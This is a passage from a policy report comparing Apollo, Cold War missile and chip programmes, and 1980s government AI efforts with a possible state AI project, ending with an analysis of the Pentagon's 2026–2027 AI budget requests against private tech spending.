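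Apollo's spending peaked in 1966 at 2.2% of the federal budget and 0.4% of GDP, the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak. NASA as a whole received 4.4% of the federal budget that year, which works out to about 0.8% of GDP. Writers use both figures as benchmarks for an AI project, but the higher one includes NASA's other programs.

Apollo's funding peaked three years before the first landing. The Planetary Society thinks this timing helped the programme meet its deadline, because engineers had the money while they were still solving the hard problems. Few later NASA programmes had such early funding, and most ran late.

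Apollo employed 400,000 people, according to Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019). Companies competed for NASA's contracts, and the winners chose and supervised their own subcontractors. NASA coordinated this work using "systems management", a set of methods that the American missile programmes had developed. Engineers settled on a sound design early, controlled every later change to it, and tested how the parts worked together. Planners tracked 90,000 key events across 800 organisations or units, noting which had to come first and how long each would take.

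Money also paid for extensive ground testing. During ten years of work on the lunar module, the craft that landed on the Moon, technicians recorded 14,247 test failures or anomalies. They explained all but 22, and replaced the parts involved in the other 22. Even so, a fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three astronauts. Investigators wrote a 3,300-page report, the contractor North American reorganised its top management, and NASA made thousands of changes to the spacecraft. By 1968 the programme was back on schedule, and on 20 July 1969 two Americans walked on the Moon.

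### Why the Soviet Union lost

The Soviet Union approved its own Moon landing on 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's announcement. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* explains that Soviet managers thought they could discount the American timetable until NASA launched a test version of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit in May 1964. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer behind Sputnik, was already building a giant rocket called the N1, but for a long time it had no definite mission. He had designed it to lift 75 tons into orbit and now had to raise that to 95 tons, still less than the 130 tons the American Saturn V could lift.

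The Soviets also spent far less on space than the Americans did, Erickson writes, though it was about twice as large a share of their national output. An American estimate of August 1964, released through the document archive The Black Vault (1964), put total Soviet space spending up to then at $6 billion to $10 billion, and American spending substantially higher. The range was wide mainly because the analysts did not know when the Soviet lunar programme had started or would start in earnest.

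The missile race made the shortage worse. The organisations building the N1 were also building ICBMs, and the armed forces, which largely controlled the money, cared much more about the ICBMs. Siddiqi (2014) recounts in *Fighting Each Other* that Marshal Andrei Grechko, who became defence minister in 1967, told an official who asked for help that he would provide neither people nor money and that he was against flights to the Moon.

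Siddiqi writes mainly about a quarrel over fuel between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the country's best designer of rocket engines. Korolev wanted the N1 to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, which was efficient and cheap, but the oxygen had to stay very cold. Glushko wanted propellants that could sit in a rocket for long periods, which suited missiles. In July 1962 an expert commission unanimously sided with Korolev, but Glushko refused to build the engines. Khrushchev tried to make peace by inviting both men and their wives to his country house, without success. The work went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose organisation made jet engines for aircraft and had never flown a rocket engine.

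Kuznetsov's engines were advanced but fairly small, so the first stage of the N1 needed 30 of them firing together. Testing that arrangement on the ground would have required an expensive new stand, which the programme had neither the money nor the time to build. Most of the facilities at the country's main engine-testing site were also being used for Glushko's missile engines. As a result, no one fired a complete first stage until the first launch.

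All four N1 launches failed before the first stage had finished burning. RussianSpaceWeb dates them to 21 February and 3 July 1969, 27 June 1971 and 23 November 1972. The second rocket's explosion wrecked a launch pad less than two weeks before Apollo 11 took off. The government cancelled the lunar programme in May 1974, when a fifth rocket was almost ready. It had also wasted money on a rival Moon rocket. Glushko and another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, won state funding for it in the mid-1960s, while more than 500 organisations were working on the N1, and the government dropped it in 1968.

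Erickson blames the Soviet political system, arguing that closed, authoritarian states struggle to coordinate complex engineering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same system had launched Sputnik and Gagarin with many of the same people. Siddiqi argues more convincingly that designers who made weapons had protectors in the armed forces and the Communist Party, so they could ignore decisions they disliked. The Soviet state owned every organisation involved and still could not make two of its chief designers work together, while NASA got thousands of people at private companies to follow a single plan. Better management might not have been enough, given how late the Soviets started and how little they had to spend, but it would at least have left them with one properly funded rocket.

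### What the victory bought

Apollo repaired the damage that Sputnik had done to American prestige. It also produced better methods for running large projects and gave early chipmakers an important customer. But NASA's share of the federal budget fell from 4.4% in 1966 to about 1% within ten years. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, and NASA's next budget proposal stated that Apollo had accomplished its objectives and that further "funding is not required".

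Having a fixed goal made the spending easier to justify and, later, easier to stop. The United States gradually lost much of the capacity it had paid for. From 2011 to 2020 it had no spacecraft that could carry people into orbit, so NASA bought seats on Russian ones. SpaceX, a private American company with NASA contracts, ended that dependence and now launches far more rockets than any government. The state no longer owned the leading rockets. Artemis, NASA's current programme to return to the Moon, has also had much less money than Apollo. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, expects it to cost about $105 billion up to its first landing, against $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars.

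Winning the race to the Moon did not slow Soviet missile production. On 1 October 1972, two months before the last Moon landing, the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to an intelligence paper in The Black Vault. That was about 50% more than the roughly 1,000 that the United States had been aiming for ten years earlier. American analysts had predicted far too many Soviet missiles in the 1950s, then predicted too few in the 1960s. The CIA's *Part II Soviet Strategic Force Development from Intentions and Capabilities* blames them for failing to see how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States. The American build-up may have given those leaders a reason to do so.

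The two races did differently on the five conditions:

| Condition | Missiles | Moon landing |
|---|---|---|
| Outspending rivals | Probably met at first, but the Soviet Union later built more launchers | Met |
| Money speeds progress | Met | Met |
| Copying is costly | Partly met, since the Soviet Union was willing to pay | Met, since no other country has landed people on the Moon |
| State control | Met | Met, through contracts with companies |
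| Lead turns into power over rivals | Mostly not met, because the Soviet Union could still retaliate | Not met, because a landing threatens nobody |

### Whether AI has a finish line

Everyone could see who had won the race to the Moon, and nothing the Soviet Union did later could change the result. A lead in AI is much less secure, because the company with the best model can lose first place when a competitor releases its next one. There is also no agreed point at which the AI race would end. The U.S.-China Commission defines AGI much more strictly than Rendall and colleagues do, so a model might meet the looser definition years before it met the stricter one, and two governments could both claim to have won.

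In this respect AI is more like the missile race, where either side could always build more. The United States had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union in 1961 but fewer by 1972. A government could still follow Kennedy's example and choose an AI goal with a deadline and a clear test of success, such as a system that designs a working fusion reactor. It might well win, but its rivals would keep the AI they already had, just as the Soviet Union kept its missiles after Apollo 11.

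People who expect an intelligence explosion think the AI race does have a finish line, the point where AI systems can do AI research without human help. The first project to reach it would start improving faster than its rivals, so its lead would grow. If that is right, coming first would matter far more in AI than it did in the race to the Moon, even if nobody outside the winning laboratory noticed at the time.

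Laboratories can automate research one task at a time, so there may be no particular day on which anyone crosses a finish line. The followers would also be automating their own research. Whether the leader pulled away would depend on how much faster its progress became and whether it still had to wait for chips and experiments. Governments would have trouble judging this from outside. Between 1957 and 1961, American analysts could watch every important Soviet missile test, yet they overestimated the Soviet missile force by a factor of ten or more. A rival's automated research would be harder to observe than a missile test, so a government that feared falling behind could easily spend a fortune to close a gap that did not exist.

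## Computers, chips and the first military AI programmes

In the early 1960s, the best way to make computers small enough for Minuteman missiles and Apollo spacecraft was the integrated circuit, or chip, which puts a whole electronic circuit on a single piece of silicon. Almost nobody else wanted chips at the time, and military and space orders paid for their first years of production. Private buyers then took over the market. Computing is the closest historical case to AI because both are general-purpose technologies. It is also the field in which governments first spent heavily on machine intelligence, in the United States and Japan in the 1980s.

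### How government orders created the chip market

The US armed forces spent the 1950s looking for ways to make electronics smaller, but the research they funded did not produce the integrated circuit, or chip. The Army spent $26 million on one approach, the "micromodule", while the Navy and the Air Force backed others. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, points out that the integrated circuit did not fit into any of these programmes. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working one in 1958 without government funding, though he knew the military was interested. A year later Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor found a way to manufacture them in quantity.

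Private customers were sceptical. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers. NASA took the risk in 1962, when it chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for the guidance system of the Minuteman II missile. The Apollo computer project needed 200,000 Fairchild circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*. Slomovic reproduces figures that the economist John Tilton published in 1971, with estimates of government purchases up to 1964. Subtracting government purchases from total output gives the private purchases:

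| Year | Government purchases (millions of dollars) | Private purchases (millions of dollars) | Government share of US chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government's share fell even though its purchases grew almost thirtyfold, because private purchases went from nothing to $197 million in six years. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats a claim that NASA was buying 60% of American chips by the mid-1960s. The claim could be true of 1963 or 1964 but not of 1965. According to the Computer History Museum, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user by 1965, so Apollo's share must have been less than half of the government's 72%.

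Large orders made chips cheaper because manufacturers learned by producing them. A chipmaker processes a thin slice of silicon, called a wafer, that holds many copies of the same circuit, and at first most are defective. Suppose a wafer costs $1,000 to process and holds 200 chips. If 10% of them work, each good chip costs $50. If practice raises that to 50%, each costs $10. A company with no customers for $50 chips would never get enough practice to make the $10 ones. The Air Force and NASA were willing to buy the expensive chips, and they paid while work was still in progress, which reduced the companies' risk. According to figures from the writer Fred Kaplan, quoted by FedTech, a chip that cost $32 in 1961 cost $1.25 in 1971.

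Civilian sales began with low-end chips. When Fairchild cut its prices in May 1964, two competitors told the trade magazine Electronics (1964) that the company was dumping chips that could not meet government specifications. Competitors had reason to complain, but their claim is plausible because a chip that fails a missile's temperature limits may work well in an office. By November 1965 a simple Fairchild logic chip cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965).

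In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce estimated that $2 million of government research money had led to about $100 million of research spending, most of it by companies. Some of that spending may have been a response to military demand rather than the subsidy, since Noyce also credited the military with providing a market, and companies spend on research when they expect orders. Slomovic cites a 1977 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found almost no major semiconductor innovation had come directly from defence-sponsored projects. The government was much more effective as a customer, because it could specify what it needed (low weight, low power and few failures) and leave the design to whoever could meet those requirements.

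It is harder to say how much time the orders saved. Telephone exchanges and large computers would eventually have needed something like the chip anyway, and Slomovic considers the possibility that government money brought the industry forward by only a few years. Even a few years could matter, since the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted about that long.

### The Pentagon tries to get its influence back

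By 1979 military and aerospace buyers took only 10% of American semiconductors, down from half in 1960. Chipmakers now designed for calculators, cars and office computers. Military orders were small and unpredictable, and suppliers had to pass demanding tests and keep supplying the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Weapons therefore contained older chips than many civilian products did.

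The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, which ran from 1980 to 1990. It was the government's largest semiconductor research effort of the decade, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). Its expected cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Six groups of contractors had to make chips with features 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, and three then went on to 0.5 microns. All six delivered working chips, but only IBM, which had promised the least, did so on time.

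Getting the chips into weapons proved harder than making them. In 1988 Slomovic could find only one military system that was receiving them, the F-111D jet. Contractors blamed the managers of weapons programmes, who did not want to risk untried and expensive parts. The Pentagon had tried to overcome this reluctance with subsidies. GAO (1985), Congress's auditor, advised the defence secretary not to approve another $62.2 million in subsidies, but the Pentagon disagreed and Congress increased funding.

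VHSIC also shows how government controls can hinder progress. The Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union would copy the chips, so it restricted their sale and the publication of research. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out of the programme partly because of these restrictions. In 1988 Intel was about to release the 80486, a processor for ordinary computers that it had developed with its own money. The chip had more than a million transistors and features one micron wide. The contractors inside the programme wanted to sell to civilians and keep the technology from their competitors, while the Pentagon wanted to limit civilian sales and share the technology among defence contractors. IBM got round this by combining VHSIC designs with its proprietary technology, which the government could not make it share.

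The managers of VHSIC judged it a success. The VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990) describes the programme's products as steadily entering both weapons and commercial industry. Slomovic thought the programme had probably given American weapons several years' advantage over Soviet ones. Both judgements may be right, but the programme did not make the Pentagon the industry's leading customer again. In 1977, shortly before it began, the government bought $536 million of semiconductors in a market of almost $4.6 billion.

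### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

The Soviet state owned the whole computer industry, so it did not have to compete with private customers for engineers' attention, but this did not give it a lead. According to Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, declassified records show that in 1967 the leadership accepted expert advice that its measures to speed up computer development had failed and that the gap with advanced countries was still growing. The government chose to clone American machines and ignored the alternatives that leading scientists proposed. Bodrova and Kalinov blame this partly on ministries that put their own interests first and partly on leaders who did not see how much computers would matter.

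The new machines, called Ryad, copied IBM's System/360. Copying made sense because Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another, so a program written for one was usually useless on the rest. All the models in IBM's family could run the same programs, and a compatible Soviet machine could use IBM's enormous stock of software. The Soviet Union also got five East European allies to join the work, some of them reluctantly.

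The Soviet Ryad computer programme soon fell behind. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), planners had apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but would probably make a few hundred. The Soviet Union produced about 1,300 computers of all kinds in 1972, against more than 20,000 in the United States. One Ryad model cost $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, about five times as much as its IBM counterpart. The official rate probably exaggerates the difference, but the machine also cost three times as much as an older Soviet computer.

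Soviet agents may have obtained IBM computers, but the CIA noted that having a machine to inspect did not make it easier to move from the laboratory to mass production. When the Soviets chose to copy IBM in 1967, they were not yet mass-producing integrated circuits or the multilayer boards that connect them. They had faced the same difficulty with the atomic bomb, when they had the plans but still had to build the factories. But a copy of the 1945 bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1949, whereas IBM began selling the System/360 in the mid-1960s and had replaced it with a better series by the time the first Soviet copies, the Ryad machines, went into production.

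The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) put the Soviet lag in general-purpose computers at about seven years in the mid-1970s. It forecast that the lag would grow, and that in the late 1980s the Soviets would be using machines comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s. The agency had badly misjudged Soviet missiles, but Soviet archives support this forecast. Copying had reduced the risk of choosing a bad design, but it meant that the Soviets always started from one IBM had already finished.

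The historian Chris Miller, quoted by Big Think, adds an economic reason. Chipmakers need to sell huge volumes to pay for the next round of research. American companies had a vast civilian market and could draw on cheap labour in Southeast Asia and expertise in Europe and Japan. The Soviet government could order factories to make chips, but it had neither of these advantages.

### Strategic Computing

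In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk research for the Pentagon, published a plan to create "machine intelligence". DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed to spend about $600 million in the first five years, on everything from chip production to software that could see, understand speech and reason. It tied the research to three military products:

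- The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself.
- The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", a computer assistant in the cockpit.
- The Navy would get a system to help commanders manage a battle around an aircraft carrier.

DARPA expected the demands of these products to advance the technology, much as Minuteman had done for chips. Much of the reasoning would come from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

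Roland and Shiman (2002) give the fullest account of the programme in *Strategic Computing*. DARPA commissioned their history and later stopped funding it, so they had unusual access to the programme and little reason to flatter it. They estimate that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, and conclude that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. Expert systems and computer vision had seemed the most promising technologies but disappointed the most. Researchers could not build a general-purpose expert system that combined the various methods of reasoning, and no vision program could reliably interpret camera images. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's associate, and shifted its attention to faster computers.

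Management was partly to blame. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to fund good research and see which products became possible. His superior, Robert Cooper, wanted to promise products, because Congress and the armed services would pay for those. The plan contained both ideas, and nobody reconciled them. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. Senior staff kept leaving, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 took money from work that depended on other parts of the programme.

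A review of the book, *ARPA and SCI*, puts more weight on timing and suggests that many of the goals were out of reach in the 1980s however well anyone managed the work. The hardware supports this view. DARPA hoped that a computer running ten billion instructions a second could see, hear, speak and think like a person. A single advanced AI chip now does roughly 100,000 times as many basic operations a second, and developers use many thousands of such chips to train a frontier model. Some of the difference arises because the methods that eventually worked need more calculation than those of the 1980s.

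The programme was also small. Its budget of about $100 million a year was roughly 0.002% of US GDP, one two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Its results are therefore not proof that a crash programme in AI would have failed. More money would certainly have bought more computers, but probably not the thirty years of chip improvements that later made AI work. Private customers paid for most of those improvements.

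Defenders of Strategic Computing can point to real gains. Its speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their targets, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University continued to develop self-driving vehicles. The programme also helped prove that computers with many processors working in parallel were practical. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART, a program for planning military transport, was valuable enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. They do not say how this was calculated, so it is best to treat the claim only as evidence that DART was useful.

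Bowen observes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA was spending these sums. The comparison is slightly unfair to DARPA, since the web runs on the internet, which grew out of a network DARPA had funded from the 1960s. But even a well-informed agency like DARPA could not tell which part of computing was about to matter most. Kahn, who had helped build that network, wanted networking in Strategic Computing, but a colleague kept it out until the late 1980s.

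### Japan's Fifth Generation

Strategic Computing owed some of its support in Congress to fear of Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had begun the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that used many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers.

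The project ended without producing the computers it had promised, which were meant to solve problems by reasoning as people do. Its managers admitted this failure, Tech Monitor reported at the time. Most participating companies had built a single prototype and put none into production. The ministry gave the software away, but it would not run on commercial computers unless someone paid to convert it. Tokyo Weekender suggests that the decision to design an entirely new kind of computer, separate from IBM's, put off talented people. Participants also could not benefit from the rapid improvement of ordinary machines, which commercial customers were paying for.

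Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that critics have judged the project by the wrong standard. They say it was meant to do basic research to benefit the international community and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. This fairly answers complaints about the lack of products, and it fits the decision to give the software away. It does not excuse the failure to build reasoning computers, which were a research goal.

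Other defenders emphasise training and the organisation of research. The New York Times credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science, a number that must include many outside the core staff. Treleaven argues in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the project's main effect abroad was to change how governments organised research. Before it, European companies and universities had little contact with each other, even within one country. He considers the shared national plan the project's most valuable product, because experts had gathered the best ideas from around the world, agreed on a direction and distributed the results to industry.

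Strategic Computing lacked a shared plan, but the other programme had one and also missed its main goal. This makes it less likely that better management would have rescued the American programme. Both relied heavily on hand-written rules and logic, and neither had anything like the data or computing power used to train later systems.

Americans had overestimated the danger from Japan, as they had overestimated Soviet missiles. Roland and Shiman write that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, and they credit this partly to Strategic Computing and partly to private companies and other government programmes.

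### What defence research does for the rest of the economy

Spending that misses its official target can still leave a country better at research. Economists have tried to measure this effect, but governments often support industries that are already growing, so an industry that does well after receiving public money might have done well without it.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used changes in defence research budgets to measure how public funding affects companies' own research spending. Wars and political tensions change these budgets for reasons that have little to do with the prospects of, say, the chemical industry. They estimated how much of each national change would normally reach a given industry, and used those estimates to isolate the effect of public money. Their data cover industries in rich countries and individual French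 companies. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies increased their own research spending by around 5%. Employment of researchers rose too, so the money did not simply raise researchers' wages.

Defence research had a positive but modest effect on productivity. If it rose by one percentage point relative to an industry's output, yearly productivity growth rose by less than a tenth of its previous rate, for example from 1% to just under 1.1%. These figures are averages over many industries and ordinary budget changes, and may be a poor guide to AI, where private firms already spend far more than any military.

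Gross and Sampat, in *America, Jump-Started* (2023), study a much larger shock. During the Second World War the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, under Vannevar Bush, spent about half a billion dollars on research contracts in fields such as radar and medicine. Gross and Sampat compared combinations of place and technology, such as electronics in a particular county, that received different amounts of this money. Patenting in the heavily supported combinations pulled ahead after the war and stayed ahead until at least the 1970s. By 1970 they produced roughly 50% more patents than comparable ones with little or no support. New companies and jobs also appeared in those places. The wartime money evidently started local concentrations of skilled people and firms that kept growing after it stopped.

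These results support the claim that military money can make a country richer and more inventive, but not the claim that it can give the country a lead its rivals cannot close. A country can expand its research capacity without gaining a lead if its rivals expand theirs at least as fast. Moretti and his colleagues found that government-funded research in one country also raised private research in the same industry in other countries. A government that wants its allies to prosper should welcome this effect, but it undermines an exclusive lead, even without espionage.

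The American government even encouraged such leaks at home. It usually wanted a second supplier for each chip, so a company that won an order often had to teach a competitor how to make its product. This spread knowledge quickly and strengthened the industry. It also prevented any single organisation, including the government, from keeping the technology to itself.

### Which conditions held

In the early 1960s the US government easily outspent everyone else on chips, but private buyers overtook it in 1967. Government money had sped up progress because chipmakers mainly lacked manufacturing experience, which they could gain by filling large orders. Large budgets did much less for machine intelligence in the 1980s because nobody knew what to build.

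Copying worked better for Japan than for the Soviet Union, which fell further behind while it copied. Japan was an American ally whose firms sold to the same customers as American ones, and it caught up and in some products went ahead. By 1988, according to press reports, Japanese companies made 90% of the newest memory chips, although Slomovic notes that this figure left out the large number that IBM made for its own use. The US government responded with a trade agreement that limited Japanese sales, and with Sematech, a research consortium to help American industry keep up with a commercial rival rather than a military one. The government contributed $100 million a year to Sematech and companies contributed $150 million.

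The state lacked control of the technology almost from the start. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 with its own money. It told the military only a week before telling the public, because it feared that officials would classify the invention. Twenty years later the government was one customer among many. When it later tried to require secrecy in return for funding through the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, some of the best companies declined to take part.

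The lead in computing did eventually turn into military power. Chips made conventional weapons accurate enough to hit small targets at long range, and the Soviet Union had no effective response when the United States began to deploy them. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Miller writes that Soviet defence officials feared a precise conventional strike might even disable their nuclear forces. By the time Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, he argues, Soviet leaders believed they had already lost the arms race for lack of computing power. This fear does not prove that such a strike would have worked, and the Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear weapons. Still, it is better evidence of a technological lead influencing a rival than anything from the Moon landing. The new weapons arrived about twenty years after the first Minuteman orders, and the United States could use its lead this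 way only because spending by civilian customers had kept extending it.

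## How much militaries spend on AI compared with private firms

In 1962 the US government bought every chip that American companies sold. In AI, private firms are by far the largest buyers. The US military's largest request for AI computing, which Congress has not approved, is $46 billion. Five American technology firms together spend that much on property and equipment in about 18 days.

### What the Pentagon asked for

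For fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, most of it for drones. The items plainly about AI were small. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) lists $250 million for an "artificial intelligence ecosystem", $145 million for AI in attack drones and naval systems, and $500 million for AI at Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks.

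The fiscal 2027 request was much larger. These figures come from the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), published by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

| Item | Request (billions of dollars) | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | Drones, defences against drones, logistics and training |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Data centres, AI chips and the cost of running them |
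| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| AI "pace setting projects" | 0.5 | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |
| Total | 102.5 | |

More than half of the $100 billion that headlines describe as military AI spending is for drones, and most of the drone money is for equipment and the people who use it. About $16.9 billion would go to unmanned vehicles for air, land and sea, $14.4 billion to defences against enemy drones, $13.5 billion to logistics, including thousands of modular containers, and $4.3 billion to training operators and commanders. Only $4.5 billion, or 8% of the drone money, is mainly for the software and control systems that let drones work together. The drone money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office created in 2025. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion in one year,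 according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

The $46 billion is closer to what supporters of a state project have in mind. Of this, $29.5 billion is for the "AI Arsenal", a plan for secure data centres at several sites and a first fleet of AI supercomputers to put in them. A Pentagon official called this "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure" in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The other $16.5 billion would go to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, with $12.3 billion for operations and maintenance and $4.2 billion for equipment.

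The Pentagon argues for the plan mostly on grounds of efficiency. Its offices have been buying small, disconnected groups of AI chips as needed, which it calls "fiscally unsustainable". One shared system would let the government buy in bulk and run secret work on machines it owns. The plan includes regional centres next to the headquarters of the main military commands, and small computing units in containers that troops could take into the field. Both are suited to running AI models but not to training a very large one, which is easiest when all the chips are close together.

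The plan mentions a "strategic training core", so some of the chips could train models. But the Pentagon gives no figure for it, and the request has no item for building a frontier model. The military is fitting commercial models into its planning, intelligence and supply systems, and would most likely use the new machines to run those models on secret data and adapt them to military tasks. The $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence could include a secret frontier project, but the five firms together spend about that much in a day.

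### What happened to the money in Congress

The Pentagon asked for all $46 billion through reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome opposition, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, so a party that controls both chambers can pass one alone. Republicans had used reconciliation a year earlier to approve roughly $150 billion of extra defence money, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. For fiscal 2027 the administration sought another $350 billion through reconciliation, on top of a regular defence budget of about $1.1 trillion.

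Even Republicans who wanted a bigger military disliked the plan. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee, which writes the House's spending bills, called it "risky and uncoordinated". The defence bill it approved by 34 votes to 27 gave the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group $1 billion, less than a fiftieth of what the Pentagon wanted. MeriTalk's account of the bill's main technology items includes hypersonic weapons and missile defence but no AI infrastructure. The committee also demanded scrutiny of data centres proposed on military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026).

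The Pentagon continued to seek funding in August, when its leaders met privately with Republican senators. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, argued that the United States needed to spend heavily on AI to stay ahead of China. Gökmen (2026) relays this account from Axios in *Pentagon seeks 4th budget reconciliation package on military funds*. Officials hoped to pass another reconciliation bill between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January.

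The Republicans then lost both chambers of Congress. Within days, McDougall (2026) reported in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option, and that the Democrat expected to lead the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion.

In mid-November Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee released their own defence bill, worth $1.07 trillion. It moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget. The transfers named in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, come to about $61 billion:

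- about $41 billion for long-term munitions contracts
- $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system
- $5.7 billion for F-35 fighter jets
- $5 billion for drones and defences against them

That leaves about $8 billion. Most of that is probably extra money for military satellites, which was also in the reconciliation request. Even if the whole $8 billion went to AI infrastructure, the Pentagon would get less than a fifth of the $46 billion it asked for.

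The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives two good reasons to distrust one-off payments. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation bill, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money to contracts or other uses. The committee also argued that manufacturers will not build new factories for a payment that may not be repeated. A large budget doesn't help a state much in a race if officials take years to spend it. Companies can approve data centres and keep buying chips without waiting for Congress.

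The Senate bill is only a committee draft, and by 30 November none of the twelve annual spending bills for fiscal 2027, including the one for defence, had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December and mostly continues the previous year's spending. Joe Courtney, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to extend it into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. A longer stopgap would be bad for the AI plan because new programmes have no previous year's spending to continue. The $4.2 billion equipment line received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

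On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said that reconciliation was no longer "the path" for next year. He still hoped to reach a total defence budget of $1.5 trillion through "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*, so the administration has not formally given up on the AI money. At the same conference Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Congress to "empower American companies to leapfrog in superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. He was therefore asking for money to help companies get ahead, rather than for a government laboratory to overtake them.

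### What private firms spend

The largest technology firms' capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets) now goes mainly to data centres and chips. In one quarter of 2026, five US technology firms spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, or about $2.5 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend as much as the Pentagon's $46 billion in 18 days, the AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion in 12 days, and $922 billion in a year. Forecasts for 2027 exceed $1 trillion.

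The comparison is rough, and most of its flaws make the private figure look too large. Capital expenditure also pays for offices, warehouses and ordinary cloud services such as storing companies' files. Firms use many of their AI chips to answer customers' questions rather than to train new models. The five firms compete with one another, so no single project gets all the money.

These flaws would have to be very large to change the result. The Pentagon's $46 billion request is 5% of what the five firms would spend in a year. The two sums would be equal only if the Pentagon spent its entire request on frontier AI and only 5% of the firms' spending supported it, and neither is plausible. If a quarter of the private spending supported frontier AI, it would come to $230 billion a year, five times the Pentagon's request.

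Other flaws in the comparison make government spending look too large. The $12.3 billion for operations and maintenance is not capital expenditure, and without it the request falls to $33.7 billion, or 13 days of private spending. The private figure also leaves out researchers' salaries, which are a major cost of building frontier models.

The Pentagon can also lend money through its Office of Strategic Capital, which has authority to lend up to $200 billion. The reconciliation request included $20 billion to support those loans. Loans can attract private money, so their effect may be large relative to their cost to taxpayers. But the office also has to support other industries important to defence, and $200 billion is less than the five firms spent in one quarter.

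### The comparison with the bomb and the Moon landing

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years. The Senate Appropriations Committee put its $1.07 trillion defence bill at 3.22% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. On that basis the shares compare as follows:

| Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
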